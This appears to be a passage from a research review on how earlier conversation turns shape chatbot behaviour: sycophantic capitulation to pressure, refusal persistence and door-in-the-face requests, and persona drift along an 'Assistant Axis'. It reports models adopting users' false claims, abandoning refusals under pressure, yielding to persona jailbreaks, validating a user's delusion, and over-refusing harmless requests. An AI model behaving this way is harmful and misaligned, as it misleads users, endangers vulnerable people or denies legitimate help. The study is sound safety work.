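Neither an outright admission of error nor a system message restored more pairs than a request to ignore the argument. The low figure for self-verification is weak evidence about models that reason before they answer, because the test measured the probability of the next letter, which left the model no room to check anything.

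The pass mark is demanding, and some failures are near misses. Qwen2.5-14B on TruthfulQA had a gap of 0.037 after the ordinary reset, outside the limit, although the reset had undone about 96% of the shift. (The count of two is itself slightly puzzling. By the published gaps and accuracies, at most one pair meets all five conditions after an ordinary reset. The second may be Llama-3.1-8B on TruthfulQA, if a negative gap counted as a pass.)

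The fresh start had to succeed, since it reproduces the clean context word for word. The summary and the reconstruction are more informative because neither indicates which answer the user had pushed, so that answer's influence can't explain why the summary failed on three pairs and the reconstruction on two. The new wording must have shifted the models' answers a little, and it may have contributed to some of the other failures in the table. Shnaidman wrote both as fixed texts, whereas a summary that a chatbot's software generates automatically from a long conversation might well preserve the false claim.

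In five pairs with large gaps, Shnaidman also removed the argument one message at a time. With the whole argument in place, the average gap after the reset was 0.462. Removing the strongest message reduced it to 0.408. Removing the medium one as well left only the tentative first suggestion, "I think the answer might be", and a gap of 0.278, 60% of the original. When he removed that suggestion too, the gap fell to 0.001. This fits the growth curve of Bigelow and colleagues, in which later examples add less than earlier ones, though the later messages may also have added little because the probability was already high. Either way, software that removes the later, more forceful messages but keeps the first would leave much of the effect in place.

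A further step kept the whole argument and added a block labelled as trusted evidence. Across the fourteen pairs, accuracy rose from 36.8% with the ordinary reset to 92.9%, and the share of questions on which the model favoured the user's wrong answer fell from 41.2% to 4.3%. But Shnaidman built the evidence from the benchmark's answer key, so high accuracy is expected. On MMLU-Pro, the models reached 90.3% with it, more than twice their accuracy without any pressure. The result shows that an earlier argument doesn't prevent a model from using good information that arrives later, but it is much weaker evidence on whether the model can recover its original answer unaided.

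### Simpler explanations for the gap

To test whether a long conversation degrades a model's answers regardless of its subject, Shnaidman replaced the pressure with the same number of neutral turns about answering factually. The average gap was −0.007, compared with 0.303 after pressure, so length alone does not explain the effect. Insistence on the *correct* answer also had an effect that persisted after the reset. The correct answer then had an average probability of 0.755, although the models got only about half of these questions right in clean contexts.

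A single remark that some people bring up the wrong answer, followed by the assistant's promise to stick to the facts, left a gap of 0.165, more than half the effect of the full argument. Quoting the claim with a warning that it was not evidence left a gap of 0.046. Shnaidman concludes that exposure alone can't account for the result, and it doesn't explain the whole gap. However, his comparison doesn't match the number of mentions. The full argument states the wrong answer three times and includes the model's replies, so some of the remaining difference may come from repetition rather than pressure.

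The wrong answers' initial plausibility can't fully explain why they were more probable after the reset. Shnaidman sorted the questions into thirds by how probable the wrong answer was for each model in a clean context. In the lowest third, the wrong answer's average probability rose from 0.0001 before the argument to 0.23 after the reset.

Finally, a model that has written "B" several times may simply go on writing "B". Shnaidman tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B by shuffling the answer letters before the last question. On TruthfulQA, the model chose the old letter 22.8% of the time, almost exactly the chance rate, but chose the old wrong answer under its new letter 54.8% of the time, so it was mostly following the content. Without the shuffle, it chose the old wrong answer 73.0% of the time. Repeating the letter, or the familiar pairing of letter and answer, therefore probably accounts for part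 of the effect in multiple-choice tests.

### When the model writes its own answer

Real users seldom ask multiple-choice questions. Shnaidman's exploratory runs with open-ended questions gave weaker results that varied more between models, and he leaves such questions to later work. He also used only one script to apply pressure, and the largest model he tested has 14 billion parameters.

Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026), in *Knowledge After Collapse*, ran the closest independent test, using written answers and newer models. They began with 1,500 factual questions and kept, for each model, only those it answered correctly in two different wordings. A user then contradicted the model up to four times, ending with an appeal to authority, but stopped as soon as the model stated the false answer as its own. The researchers then ran several separate continuations from each saved conversation, including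 asking the question again with the history in place and asking it in a fresh context.

Two small models gave in to user pressure at similar rates but differed greatly in how well they recovered after it was withdrawn. DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-7B gave in on 92.5% of questions and Meta's Llama 3.2 3B on 95.8%. With the earlier conversation still in context, the DeepSeek model then answered all 62 of its questions correctly, while Llama answered 24 of 300 correctly. In a fresh context, Llama answered 267 of the 300 correctly.

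These continuations differed in wording as well as history, so a follow-up used identical wording. Llama was right in 16 of 46 cases after the full argument, and in 42 of 46 when the history contained only the original question and a neutral acknowledgement. The corresponding differences for the Qwen and DeepSeek models were not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The exact figures are also unstable, since an earlier run of the same 46 full-argument histories under slightly different technical conditions produced 7 correct answers instead of 16.

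Models that did not return to their original answer often hedged instead of repeating the false claim. Across five models and 126 conversations with the full history, 68 of the new answers were correct, 20 repeated the false claim, and 36 hedged or declined to answer. Llama, for instance, had accepted the claim that Archduke Franz Ferdinand was assassinated in Belgrade. When asked again, it mentioned Sarajevo but would not commit to it. A multiple-choice test can't detect this kind of partial recovery, because the probability has to go to one of the options.

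The force of the argument also mattered. After ordinary disagreement, Llama recovered in 32 of 47 cases with the history in place and in 39 of 47 in a fresh context, a much smaller difference than after the scripted escalation. Models gave in to twelve other pressure messages less often than to a single plain contradiction from the main script, by 13 to 29 percentage points on average, depending on the model. The large gaps reported in this literature therefore apply to fairly forceful pressure.

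Dutta and colleagues also tested six larger open models through commercial services, the biggest being OpenAI's GPT-OSS with 120 billion weights. These gave in on only 87 of 862 questions. With the argument still in the context, they then answered 79 of the 87 correctly, against 75 in a fresh context. Deleting the history thus brought no overall benefit. Only 57 answers were correct when the question came back in new words after five neutral exchanges, so a right answer to the original wording doesn't guarantee that the false one has gone. (That continuation changed both the wording and the delay, and either could be responsible.)

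Neither study fully separates the effect of the user's claims from the effect of the model's agreement with them. When Dutta and colleagues replaced the user's last push with neutral text but kept the false answer Llama had given in response, recoveries rose only from 7 to 9 of 46. Deleting both the push and the answer raised recoveries to 20, so the model's own answer seems to cause part of the effect.

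### Whether a retracted claim should still count

One could argue in the models' defense that a user's claim is evidence. People who insist on an answer often know something, and a chatbot that never changed its answer could not be corrected. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) distinguishes messages that only express disagreement from those that supply new information, and warns that training a model to resist mere disagreement can make it worse at learning from new information.

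Dutta and colleagues ran into this problem with an automatic safeguard. Whenever a model changed its answer, the safeguard reran the question in two fresh contexts and returned the answer only if both replies agreed. On two small models, this eliminated the few lasting false answers (2 in 200). But correct answers after a genuine correction fell from 163 in 200 to none, because the fresh contexts lacked the information the user had supplied.

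The defence is reasonable while the user still holds the claim. It is much weaker once the user has retracted a claim they supported only by insisting on it. If anything, the user's rejection of an answer they had pushed for should make that answer less likely than before. A reset is a little different, since asking a model to ignore a preference doesn't concede that the preference was wrong, so some lasting effect might be defensible. But the explicit retraction restored no more pairs than the reset did.

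Another of Shnaidman's controls is even harder to reconcile with the idea that models weigh claims as evidence. When the earlier context mentioned the wrong answer only to say that it was unsupported or incorrect, the answer's probability still rose by 0.072, although such a remark should count as evidence against it.

Other experiments suggest that a claim's place in the conversation matters more than it should. Kim and Khashabi, in *Challenging the Evaluator*, found that models endorse a user's counterargument more readily when it arrives as a follow-up than when they judge both sides together. Dutta and colleagues followed small models' false answers with a new correction from the user. The models then answered correctly in 108 of 115 cases when the correction was true but unsupported, but in only 24 of 115 when it was false and came with verified evidence against it. They seem to have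 followed whatever the user asserted last, which makes their acceptance of true corrections less impressive.

### Closed models and ordinary conversations

No published experiment appears to have applied pressure to the leading closed models of 2026 and then withdrawn it. The larger open models recovered well, which gives some reason for optimism, but 87 cases across six models are weak evidence for a prediction about much stronger systems that reason at length before answering.

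*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) reports a different kind of recovery, in models' caution about claims of cause and effect. Gemini 3.1 Pro maintained this caution in 6.7% of cases at first and in 73.3% after being asked to correct itself. Three other models recovered it in 91.8% to 100% of the cases where they had lost it. However, no user had pressed a false claim and then dropped it, and asking a model to correct itself hints more strongly that something is wrong than simply returning to the question would.

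A user may also influence later answers without arguing. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of everyday chatbot use from 38 students, who sent an average of 90 messages each. They then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts, adapted from posts on a Reddit forum whose readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the user had done anything wrong. Each model answered with and without the student's earlier conversations. This paired comparison can measure the effect that earlier conversation leaves behind, although here the user had nothing to retract.

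The effect depended heavily on the model and on whether it was given the earlier conversations in full or as a short memory profile drawn from them. Without any context, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave sycophantic replies 30% of the time. The full conversations raised that rate by 12 percentage points, and the profile raised it by 45. For Claude Sonnet 4, the increases were 2 and 33 points. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change with either.

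So condensing a conversation doesn't always weaken its influence. Shnaidman's neutral summary removed most of the lingering influence because it left out all the user's claims, whereas a memory profile keeps what is personal to the user. The profiles also came with an instruction to personalise the reply, and Jain and colleagues suggest that such instructions may have a greater effect than the context itself.

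Llama 4 Scout, an open model from Meta, behaved differently. Its rate rose by 25 points with the full conversations but did not change significantly with the profiles. It also rose by 15 points after artificial conversations about facts and writing tasks, which contained nothing about the user. Jain and colleagues had to discard more than half of those artificial contexts because they made the model produce gibberish, so the 15-point increase may be an early sign of the same breakdown rather than a response to their content.

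## Refusals: what one exchange does to the next request

The experiments on user pressure used arguments that lasted several turns, but a single exchange can also change what a chatbot does next. Suppose a model declines a request and the user then asks for something milder. If earlier turns work as evidence about the speaker, the refusal should make the model more likely to decline the milder request than it would be in a fresh conversation. The model could also become more likely to comply, since a modest request may look more reasonable next to an extreme one.

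### Refusals tend to follow refusals

Simhi and colleagues measured how often a refusal follows a refusal, and likewise for sycophancy and hallucination (stating something false as fact). They used three open models with 8 to 20 billion weights and six datasets, two for each behaviour, and ran 100 conversations of 20 turns for each model on each dataset. They treated each conversation as a *Markov chain*, a process in which the chances of the next state depend only on the current one. The two states are showing the behaviour and not showing it, and the probabilities of moving between them form the *transition matrix*. For SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests, the average probabilities across the three models were as follows.

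| Current reply | Next reply is a refusal | Next reply is an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Answer | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The *trace* of the matrix is the sum of the two probabilities of staying in the same state, here 0.90 + 0.67 = 1.57. If the current reply had no effect on the next one, both rows would be the same, say 0.7 and 0.3, and the trace would be 1. A higher trace means the behaviour tends to repeat. The traces were 1.57 and 1.59 on the two refusal datasets and 1.13 and 1.12 on the two hallucination datasets. For sycophancy, the trace was 1.33 when the user hesitantly suggested a right answer and 1.14 when the user confidently suggested a wrong one.

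Subtracting 1 from the trace gives the difference that the current reply makes to the next one. In the table, a refusal follows a refusal with probability 0.90 and follows an answer with probability 0.33, a difference of 0.57. In a two-state chain, every further turn multiplies the difference by the same number:

P(refusal *n* turns later | refusal now) − P(refusal *n* turns later | answer now) = (trace − 1)^*n*

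If the difference at the next turn is 0.58, midway between the values for the two refusal datasets, it falls to 0.34 after two turns, 0.20 after three and less than 0.01 after ten. The method assumes this decline, because the effect of the starting state eventually fades in any two-state chain with a trace strictly between 0 and 2. Nobody observed the fading, so these figures are not evidence that a chatbot recovers from a refusal in about ten turns without any retraction or deletion. Simhi and colleagues also found that replies two and three turns back still helped a little to predict the next one. The chain leaves those earlier replies out, and they could make the real return slower.

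### The angle between refusing and answering

In the same paper, Simhi and colleagues looked for signs of this persistence inside the models. They recorded each model's activations at the first word of every answer, most of the way through the network. They averaged the activations separately for replies that did and didn't show the behaviour, then measured the angle between the two averages. The angle was 34 to 67 degrees for refusal, 15 to 28 for sycophancy and 6 to 14 for hallucination. Across the 18 combinations of model and dataset, the angle and the trace had a rank correlation of 0.78. The researchers call this a "geometric trap", in which a model tends to keep its behaviour when its activations would have to turn through a large angle to change it.

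The correlation is weaker evidence for a trap than it seems. The 18 points cluster by behaviour, so much of the correlation may come from refusal scoring high on both measures. Refusals also tend to open with stock phrases such as "I'm sorry", which would make the activations at the first word look distinctive whatever came before. When Simhi and colleagues shuffled the questions so that consecutive ones were unrelated, the angles stayed about the same but the traces dropped, so a large angle alone is not enough to trap a model.

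The paper offers another sign of the trap. When a model switched from one behaviour to the other, its activations turned only about 77% of the full angle on average, as if they kept something of the previous state. But the turn was 94% complete on SORRY-Bench, where refusal was highly persistent, and only about half complete on one of the hallucination datasets, where persistence was low. The paper calls these results mixed.

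For closed models, only the traces are available. GPT-5 had traces of 1.23 and 1.05 for sycophancy, and Claude Opus 4.5 had 1.40 and 0.99. Their traces for hallucination ranged from 1.02 to 1.14. Simhi and colleagues did not test refusal on these two models, because the companies' services filter some requests before the model can reply.

### Similar questions get similar replies

Simhi and colleagues put similar questions next to each other, which can produce a high trace on its own, as in the earlier example of cars and bread. A simple example is enough to reproduce their result. Suppose a model refuses 70% of the questions 95% of the time and the other 30% of them 22% of the time, and that questions of each kind are asked consecutively. Even if earlier exchanges had no influence, a refusal would follow a refusal with probability 0.88 and an answer would follow an answer with probability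 0.69, giving a trace of 1.57. The overall refusal rate would be 73%, the same as the average on SORRY-Bench.

Shuffling the topics cut the refusal traces to 1.09 and 1.04. Simhi and colleagues take this to mean that history loses its influence when the conversation is incoherent. But similar questions may have produced most of the persistence, which would explain the result equally well. Conversations that alternated between two topics behaved like the shuffled ones, as both explanations predict.

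Simhi and colleagues also ran a better test, on Llama 3.1 8B only, that keeps the question fixed and varies what came before it. They cut the pool to 200 questions so that the same ones would recur in different conversations, and kept those that appeared both after the behaviour and after its absence. They read the results as further evidence of carry-over, but for refusal the effect is far smaller. The paper doesn't add up the two rates of staying in the same state, but they sum to 1.17 on SORRY-Bench and 1.05 on the other refusal dataset, Do-Not-Answer. Subtracting 1 from each sum shows that a refusal raises the chance of another by 17 and 5 percentage points, compared with 57 and 59 in the main results.

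The labels in this part of the paper look wrong. In all six datasets, the rates labelled as repeating the behaviour and repeating its absence are in the opposite order from the main results. On Do-Not-Answer, for example, the rate labelled as a refusal following a refusal is 17%, compared with 89% in the main results. The most likely explanation is that the two rows were swapped, which would not affect their sums.

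These sums are not strictly comparable with the earlier traces. The traces average three models and include every question, while the check covers one model and leaves out any question that only ever followed refusals or only ever followed answers. Those questions probably fall in the middle of topics that the model consistently refuses or consistently answers. Dropping them removes much of the clustering by topic, but may also remove cases in which the conversation history did affect the reply. The check also doesn't isolate the effect of the refusal, since a different previous reply usually comes with a different previous question. And every refusal conversation opened with a planted example of the assistant refusing, so none can serve as a baseline without an earlier refusal.

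The paper's firmest evidence is a more modest finding, that Llama refused about 10% of the recurring SORRY-Bench questions in one conversation and answered them in another. The figure for Do-Not-Answer was 16%, and shuffling hardly changed these shares (8% and 17%). Chance can't explain the different replies, because the models always chose their most probable next word. The context clearly affects some refusals, but these figures don't show whether a previous refusal makes another more or less likely.

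### The same request after different openings

Testing whether a refusal changes a chatbot's response to the next request requires a paired comparison, with the earlier refusal as the detour. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) ran this comparison in August 2026 on nine publicly available models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In the door-in-the-face technique, which comes from social psychology, a person asks for too much, is refused, and then asks for what they wanted all along. In the original 1975 field experiment, 50% of people agreed to the smaller request after refusing the larger one, compared with 16.7% of those who heard only the smaller one.

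Jordan used 60 requests, each for a negative judgement about some class of real institutions. One was to name the one advertising agency that, in the model's opinion, is most complacent about its long-standing problems. The larger version was to rank every agency, declare the ranking objectively correct, and say that anyone who disagreed was a fool or brainwashed.

Every conversation ended with the smaller request, worded the same way in each condition. In the *cold* condition, it was the only message. In the others, it followed a harmless factual question on the same subject (such as what services advertising agencies offer), the larger version of the same request, or the larger version of a request on another subject. The model's actual reply to that first message stayed in the context. Jordan ran every combination ten times and had two judge models from other companies label the final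 reply without seeing what came before it. A reply counted as compliance only if both judges labeled it that way.

The table gives the results for four of the models.

| Model | Complied when asked cold | After a harmless question | After the larger request | Change after an unrelated larger request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3% | 10.8% | 65.8% | +16.8 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 0.3% | 13.8% | −30.5 points |
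| GPT-5.6 sol | 58.8% | 41.0% | 43.3% | −23.8 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 0.7% | 1.7% | −25.8 points |

(The last column comes from a separate comparison with its own cold runs, whose rates differed from those in the table by about two points at most.)

### One harmless question

Perhaps most surprisingly, asking and answering a single harmless factual question first lowered compliance in all nine models, by 3.7 to 34.5 percentage points and by 17.8 on average. The drop was statistically significant in seven. The other two, Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.5, complied with so few requests without the question (3.7% and 6.5%) that their rates could not fall much further. Haiku 4.5 went from complying about three times in ten to almost never.

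This contrasts with Shnaidman's control experiment, in which neutral turns had almost no average effect on multiple-choice answers. A model's answer to a question with a definite answer may be harder to change than its decision about a request it could either accept or refuse. The harmless exchange may also not be neutral in the sense the evidence account requires, because an assistant that has just given an even-handed explanation of what funeral providers do seems like one that wouldn't name the least honest of them. Jordan doesn't test this explanation.

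The result depends on the kind of request. With requests from public benchmarks, Jordan found that asking a harmless question first made no difference or slightly raised compliance. *ALTSTEER* (2026), a paper on turning flat refusals into constructive alternatives, includes a similar comparison for plainly harmful requests. After a harmless question on the same topic, the share of requests that set off an internal refusal signal fell only from 93.0% to 89.5%. This measures activations rather than replies, but it shows no sign of the large shift towards refusal that Jordan found with other requests.

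The measured effect of the larger request depends on the baseline. Haiku 4.5 complied 13.8% of the time after the larger request, compared with 29.8% when asked cold and 0.3% when the conversation opened with a harmless question. The larger request therefore lowered compliance by the first comparison and raised it by the second. Jordan calculates that using the second comparison would reverse the qualitative conclusion on five of the nine models. Both comparisons are legitimate. The first measures the difference from a new chat, and the second comes closer to measuring what the refusal adds to a conversation already under way.

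Jordan acknowledges not testing a harmless question on an unrelated subject before the request. Without that test, nobody can tell whether models became more cautious because of the harmless question's subject or because there had been an earlier exchange. The unrelated refusals have the same problem because they combine a refusal with a change of subject.

### A refusal pushes different models in opposite directions

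Refusing an unrelated larger request raised compliance with the next request by 16.8 points for Opus 5 and 10.7 points for Opus 4.5. It made no clear difference for Opus 4.8 or Sonnet 5, and it lowered compliance for the other five models by 11.8 to 30.5 points. Neither size nor general ability explains the split. Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro complied at similar rates when given the same 60 requests with no earlier exchange, but their rates moved in opposite directions after the refusal.

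Compliance was higher on all nine models when the larger request was on the same subject than when it was unrelated, although the difference was significant on only seven and was just 0.7 points on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Backing down to a smaller version of the same request therefore seems to raise compliance on nearly every model. On Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.6 sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, it doesn't raise it enough to offset the drop in compliance from making the larger request first. On the four Anthropic models other than Haiku, the net effect was a gain of 13.7 to 36.5 points.

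In a simple version of the evidence account, every refusal is a clue that the speaker is unhelpful. This fits the five models that became less compliant but not the two Opus models that became more compliant. Jordan suggests that a model tends to stay consistent with what its refusal ruled out. A model that has refused to declare a ranking objectively correct can still give a personal opinion without contradicting itself. The wording of the refusals partly fits this idea. When refusing larger requests, Opus 5 ended 90.1% of its replies by offering something else, and Haiku 4.5 ended 66.2% that way. In a separate set of requests, however, an offer that covered the smaller request no longer predicted compliance once Jordan accounted for what the request was for and whether the model had really refused the larger one.

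Both judges called Opus 5's reply to the larger request a full refusal only 57.5% of the time, and in four of 15 conversations that Jordan read by hand, it had supplied the entire ranking. After ranking every advertising agency, Opus 5 has little left to withhold when the user asks for the worst one, and in such cases it complied at least 97% of the time. After a full refusal, it complied 42.3% of the time. Those requests also had a lower cold rate, and the gain on them is still 27 to 34 points, depending on the weighting. This estimate is less secure than the main one because the model's own behaviour determines which conversations count towards it.

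None of the 5,400 final replies after a larger request mentioned a persuasion tactic, so openly recognising a trick does not explain why some models became more guarded.

### How far the door-in-the-face result extends

All 60 requests follow one template, and Jordan kept only those that Opus 5 had refused at least once in four cold attempts. They are therefore near the limit of what Opus 5 will answer, but not necessarily near other models' limits. GPT-5.6 sol, for example, complied with 26 of them every time it received them cold. The selection can't easily explain the opposite effects, because Jordan measured the cold rates again in the main experiment. But requests chosen near another model's limit might produce different results for that model.

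The refusals were also mild. When Jordan had Opus 5's cold refusals classified, 53 of 60 were based on a lack of knowledge, roughly "I would be guessing", and none were clearly based on the request being wrong. Requests for dangerous instructions get a different sort of refusal.

To test more typical refusals, Jordan took requests from ten public benchmarks and looked for ones that a model sometimes refused and sometimes answered in fresh conversations. Outside the harmful category, these made up only 2% to 15% of the requests that a model had refused at first by the main count, or 22% to 35% by a looser one. An earlier exchange may have little effect on the rest. In a smaller test, Haiku 4.5 had handled some requests the same way every time in fresh conversations, and its responses to them barely changed after a larger request.

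For requests that models sometimes refused and sometimes fulfilled, making a larger request first did not significantly increase compliance on any of the six models tested. Compliance fell by an estimated 13.3 points on Opus 5, but that estimate is based on 30 requests and could reflect anything from a loss of 33 points to a gain of 7. An unrelated refusal lowered compliance on every model with at least 20 such requests, including Opus 5. So even for one model, the direction of the effect can depend on what the user is asking for.

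Most of the refused benchmark requests were for something usable, such as instructions, code or a text to send. Jordan had 265 of them rewritten as requests for an explanation of the same topic, and the models answered 263 of these in all four fresh attempts. After a refusal, changing the type of request may therefore affect the next response much more than the user's earlier requests do.

### Trying again after a refusal

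Real users often stay with the original request and explain themselves. Zheng, Morgan and colleagues (2026), in *Useless but Safe?*, simulated such conversations with 14 models and 398 requests that look harmful but have an innocent purpose. For each request, they listed the information an innocent user would need, about 18 items on average, and counted how many the model supplied.

The first replies covered 11% to 38% of the list, depending on the model. If the user stated the innocent purpose at the start, a single reply covered 25% to 72%. If the user explained it only after the first reply, the whole conversation covered 37% to 75%. Thirteen of the models scored higher with the late explanation than with the early one. This doesn't establish that they recovered completely from the initial refusal, because the late score adds up everything the model supplied over an average of four replies,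 while the early score comes from one. A fair test for a lasting effect would compare single replies to the same final message, with and without the earlier refusal.

Without an explanation, the models recovered much less, covering 15% to 50% of the list. Replies to a user who only objected to the refusal scored 7.1 points below a model's average, while replies to one who explained the purpose scored 16.4 points above it. Zheng and colleagues also found low scores after remarks such as "I see, okay" and suggest that models treat a hesitant user with suspicion. A simpler explanation is that a user who says this hasn't asked for anything, so the reply has little to supply.

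Models can also abandon refusals they should keep. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a safety benchmark for AI agents that use software tools, measures how often a model that first refuses a dangerous request later carries it out under continued pressure. The rate was 10% or less for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6, 47% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 60% for Mistral Large 3. In Jordan's experiment, by contrast, Haiku 4.5 became much more guarded after a refusal. The tasks were very different, but the two results make it hard to describe any model as simply keeping or abandoning its refusals. *BLINDSPOT* maintains the pressure throughout, so its figures don't show whether a model that gave in would refuse the same request again later.

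Refusals may build up even in harmless conversations. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) tested several models on 30 harmless scenarios of 20 prompts each, with up to four of the model's own previous replies included at every turn. Refusals became more common as the conversations went on. The paper attributes this to replies that strayed from the expected course of the scenario and then misled the model at the next turn. But each turn brought a new prompt, so the later prompts themselves may account for some of the increase.

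### When a filter does the refusing

Some refusals come from *classifiers*, separate programs that AI companies use to scan conversations and block those that seem to break the rules. When Jordan sent 7,664 benchmark prompts to Opus 5, a classifier stopped 794 of them, and the model itself refused 790.

These blocks can carry over to later requests too. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a guide for programmers, warns that refusals will continue if the software continues a conversation after such a block without resetting the context. The programmer has to remove or rephrase the turn that set off the classifier, or clear the whole history. The guide implies that an earlier turn can keep causing blocks, whereas Jordan treats them as unaffected by anything said earlier in a conversation. Refusals probably continue because the classifier rereads the offending text with every new request.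 If so, a user who changes the subject or apologises will still get refusals until someone deletes or rewords that text.

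## The default persona: drift away from it and movement back

A single reply usually shows whether a chatbot has given in or refused, but its persona is harder to judge, so Lu and colleagues measured it inside the network, along a direction they call the Assistant Axis. Their paper describes in detail which conversations move a model away from its default persona, but has much less on whether the model returns to it. The best evidence on that comes from one worked example in the paper and a later benchmark.

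### From 275 roles to one direction

The team studied three open models: Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They drew up 275 roles, ranging from lawyers and gamers to ghosts and leviathans, with five system prompts for each. With each prompt, the model answered the same 240 questions, such as how it views people who take credit for others' work, which gave 1,200 replies per role. A judge model sorted the replies by whether the model being tested had fully become the character, had played it while still calling itself an AI, or had not played it at all.

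A language model processes text in a stack of layers, each of which produces its own activations. Lu and colleagues averaged a middle layer's activations over all the words of the replies that fitted a role. The result is a *role vector*, a point in activation space that represents the model speaking as, say, a ghost.

They then looked for the directions along which these points varied most. In all three models, the main direction ran from fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts to sober professionals such as reviewers and consultants. The default assistant lay almost at the professional end. It lay in the middle on the other main directions, so it stands out mainly for its distance from the fantastical characters.

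The Assistant Axis itself comes from a simple subtraction:

axis = (mean activation as the default assistant) − (mean of the vectors for fully played roles)

For the first term, the models answered the same 240 questions with no system prompt or with a neutral one such as "Respond as yourself". A higher position on the axis means a more assistant-like reply. The axis closely resembles the main direction of spread, but other measures are possible. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the components from which models build the assistant and other characters, constructs a similar direction and uses it only for measurement.

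The scale seems to exist before a model is trained to be an assistant. Lu and colleagues repeated the analysis on the version of Gemma trained only to predict text and found nearly the same main directions. They conclude that the later training moves a model to one region of an existing space of characters and ties it there only loosely.

They tested whether the axis affects behaviour by *steering*, which means adding a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model writes. When asked to act as an economist and say where it came from, Qwen normally replied that Alibaba had developed it, but when steered away from the assistant end, it said it was born in São Paulo. Stronger steering often made the models write mystical, theatrical prose.

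Steering towards the assistant end made the models considerably less likely to give harmful replies to *jailbreaks* (attempts to get round a model's rules). The jailbreaks were of a common kind, in which the prompt assigns a character who would willingly give harmful help. Without steering, they produced harmful replies 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same kinds of question without the jailbreak. With steering, the models avoided harmful replies mostly by giving harmless answers rather than by refusing.

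The method builds on *persona vectors*, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025. A persona vector represents a single trait, such as sycophancy. To find one, researchers write some system prompts that tell the model to show the trait and others that tell it not to, ask it the same questions under both, and subtract one average activation from the other. Chen's team also proposed using the vectors during training to prevent unwanted changes of character. The Assistant Axis doesn't show which trait has changed. The angel and demon personas are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gives more harmful answers.

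### Which conversations move a model

For the drift study, Lu and colleagues simulated conversations in four domains: coding, writing, therapy-like talk and philosophical discussion about AI. Another model played the user, based on a short biography and a topic. One simulated user was a graduate student who felt paralysed by minor feedback from an adviser. Each domain had 100 conversations of up to 15 turns for every pairing of a model with a simulated user. The team repeated the simulations with three different models as the user so that the results wouldn't depend on just one.

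The models stayed near the default persona throughout coding conversations and mostly stayed near it in writing conversations. All three moved well away from it in therapy-like and philosophical conversations. Llama drifted furthest in philosophical conversations, and Gemma also drifted in some writing conversations, probably because the users wanted a particular literary voice.

Sorting the user messages by their effect gave a clearer pattern than sorting them by the four domains. Models stayed near their default when users asked for a bounded task, a technical explanation, an edit or practical instructions. They were further from it after users pressed them to reflect on their own nature, asked what their experiences felt like, requested a specific authorial voice, or disclosed something painful.

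Some of the resulting behaviour was dangerous. In one conversation, a simulated user came to believe they were uncovering a new theory of AI sentience. Qwen hedged at first, but later told the user, whose family was worried, "You are a pioneer of the new kind of mind". In another, Llama endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind. By then, the models' positions had fallen well below the default range. Neither user went back to an ordinary request, so these cases show how far a model can drift but not whether it would have moved back.

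### Does the latest message decide?

The most relevant evidence on return comes from Lu and colleagues' analysis of 15,000 user messages from these conversations. They converted each message into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then used those numbers to predict the model's position in its next reply. The numbers accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply.

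Each message predicts the model's position well and its movement from the previous position poorly. The opposite would be true if each message pushed the model a certain distance from wherever it was. Instead, each message seems to move the model to a certain position, regardless of where it was before. If so, an ordinary request after an hour of introspective conversation should bring the model straight back to its default persona.

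But the figures are also compatible with a slow return. Suppose coding talk corresponds to a position of 10 and therapy talk to 0. After a detour into therapy talk, a model unaffected by its earlier positions would be back at 10 on the first coding request. A model that covers half the remaining distance at each turn would reach 5 on the first request, 7.5 on the second and 8.75 on the third. In a conversation that stays on one topic, both models soon settle near that topic's position. The latest message then predicts the position well in both cases, and the remaining movements are mostly noise.

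The simulated conversations stayed on one topic, and even the low figure for movement suggests this. If neighbouring messages were unrelated and the past had no influence, the message should account for about half as much of the movement as of the position, or roughly 27% to 38%. The observed figure was 10%, as one would expect if each message resembled the one before.

A further complication, which Lu and colleagues acknowledge, is that the user's messages depend on the conversation so far. A model that has begun to speak like an oracle invites the questions people would ask an oracle. The latest message therefore partly reflects the model's earlier position, and some of its predictive power may come from the earlier conversation. Including the model's previous position in the analysis would help separate the two effects, but the paper doesn't report doing this.

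### When position and behaviour come apart

Another of the paper's experiments measured the model's behaviour on a later turn, rather than its position on the axis. In the first turn, the user asked the model to play one of the 275 roles and asked it an unrelated question. In the second, the user asked something harmful, such as how to carry out a ransomware attack. Lu and colleagues combined the roles with ten opening questions to make 2,750 first turns, and paired each with 440 harmful questions.

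The further the first reply was from the assistant end, the more often the second reply was harmful, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52 depending on the model. First replies near the assistant end were very rarely followed by harmful ones. The first reply's position therefore helps predict later behaviour, but it accounts for only 15% to 27% of the variation in harm rates between first turns.

This doesn't necessarily contradict the idea that the latest message determines how the model behaves, because nobody in the experiment had ended the role. The instruction to be a demon was still in the context, so a model that answered as a demon in the second turn was still doing what the user had asked. To measure what remains of a role after it ends, the user would have had to call it off first. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) describes a separate case, in which an assigned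 character did end. The agent lost the system-level text defining its character, Paul, and then spoke of Paul as somebody else.

The closest thing to a return in the paper is a single conversation with Qwen. The user's first message told it to be an information broker who facilitates insider trading, and it began to give unethical advice while its position was far from the default. The user then mixed in ordinary requests, such as how a hobby trader should do research. Requests for explanations moved Qwen's position toward the default, and questions about the broker's background moved it away. After enough explanations, Qwen's position returned to the assistant's range.

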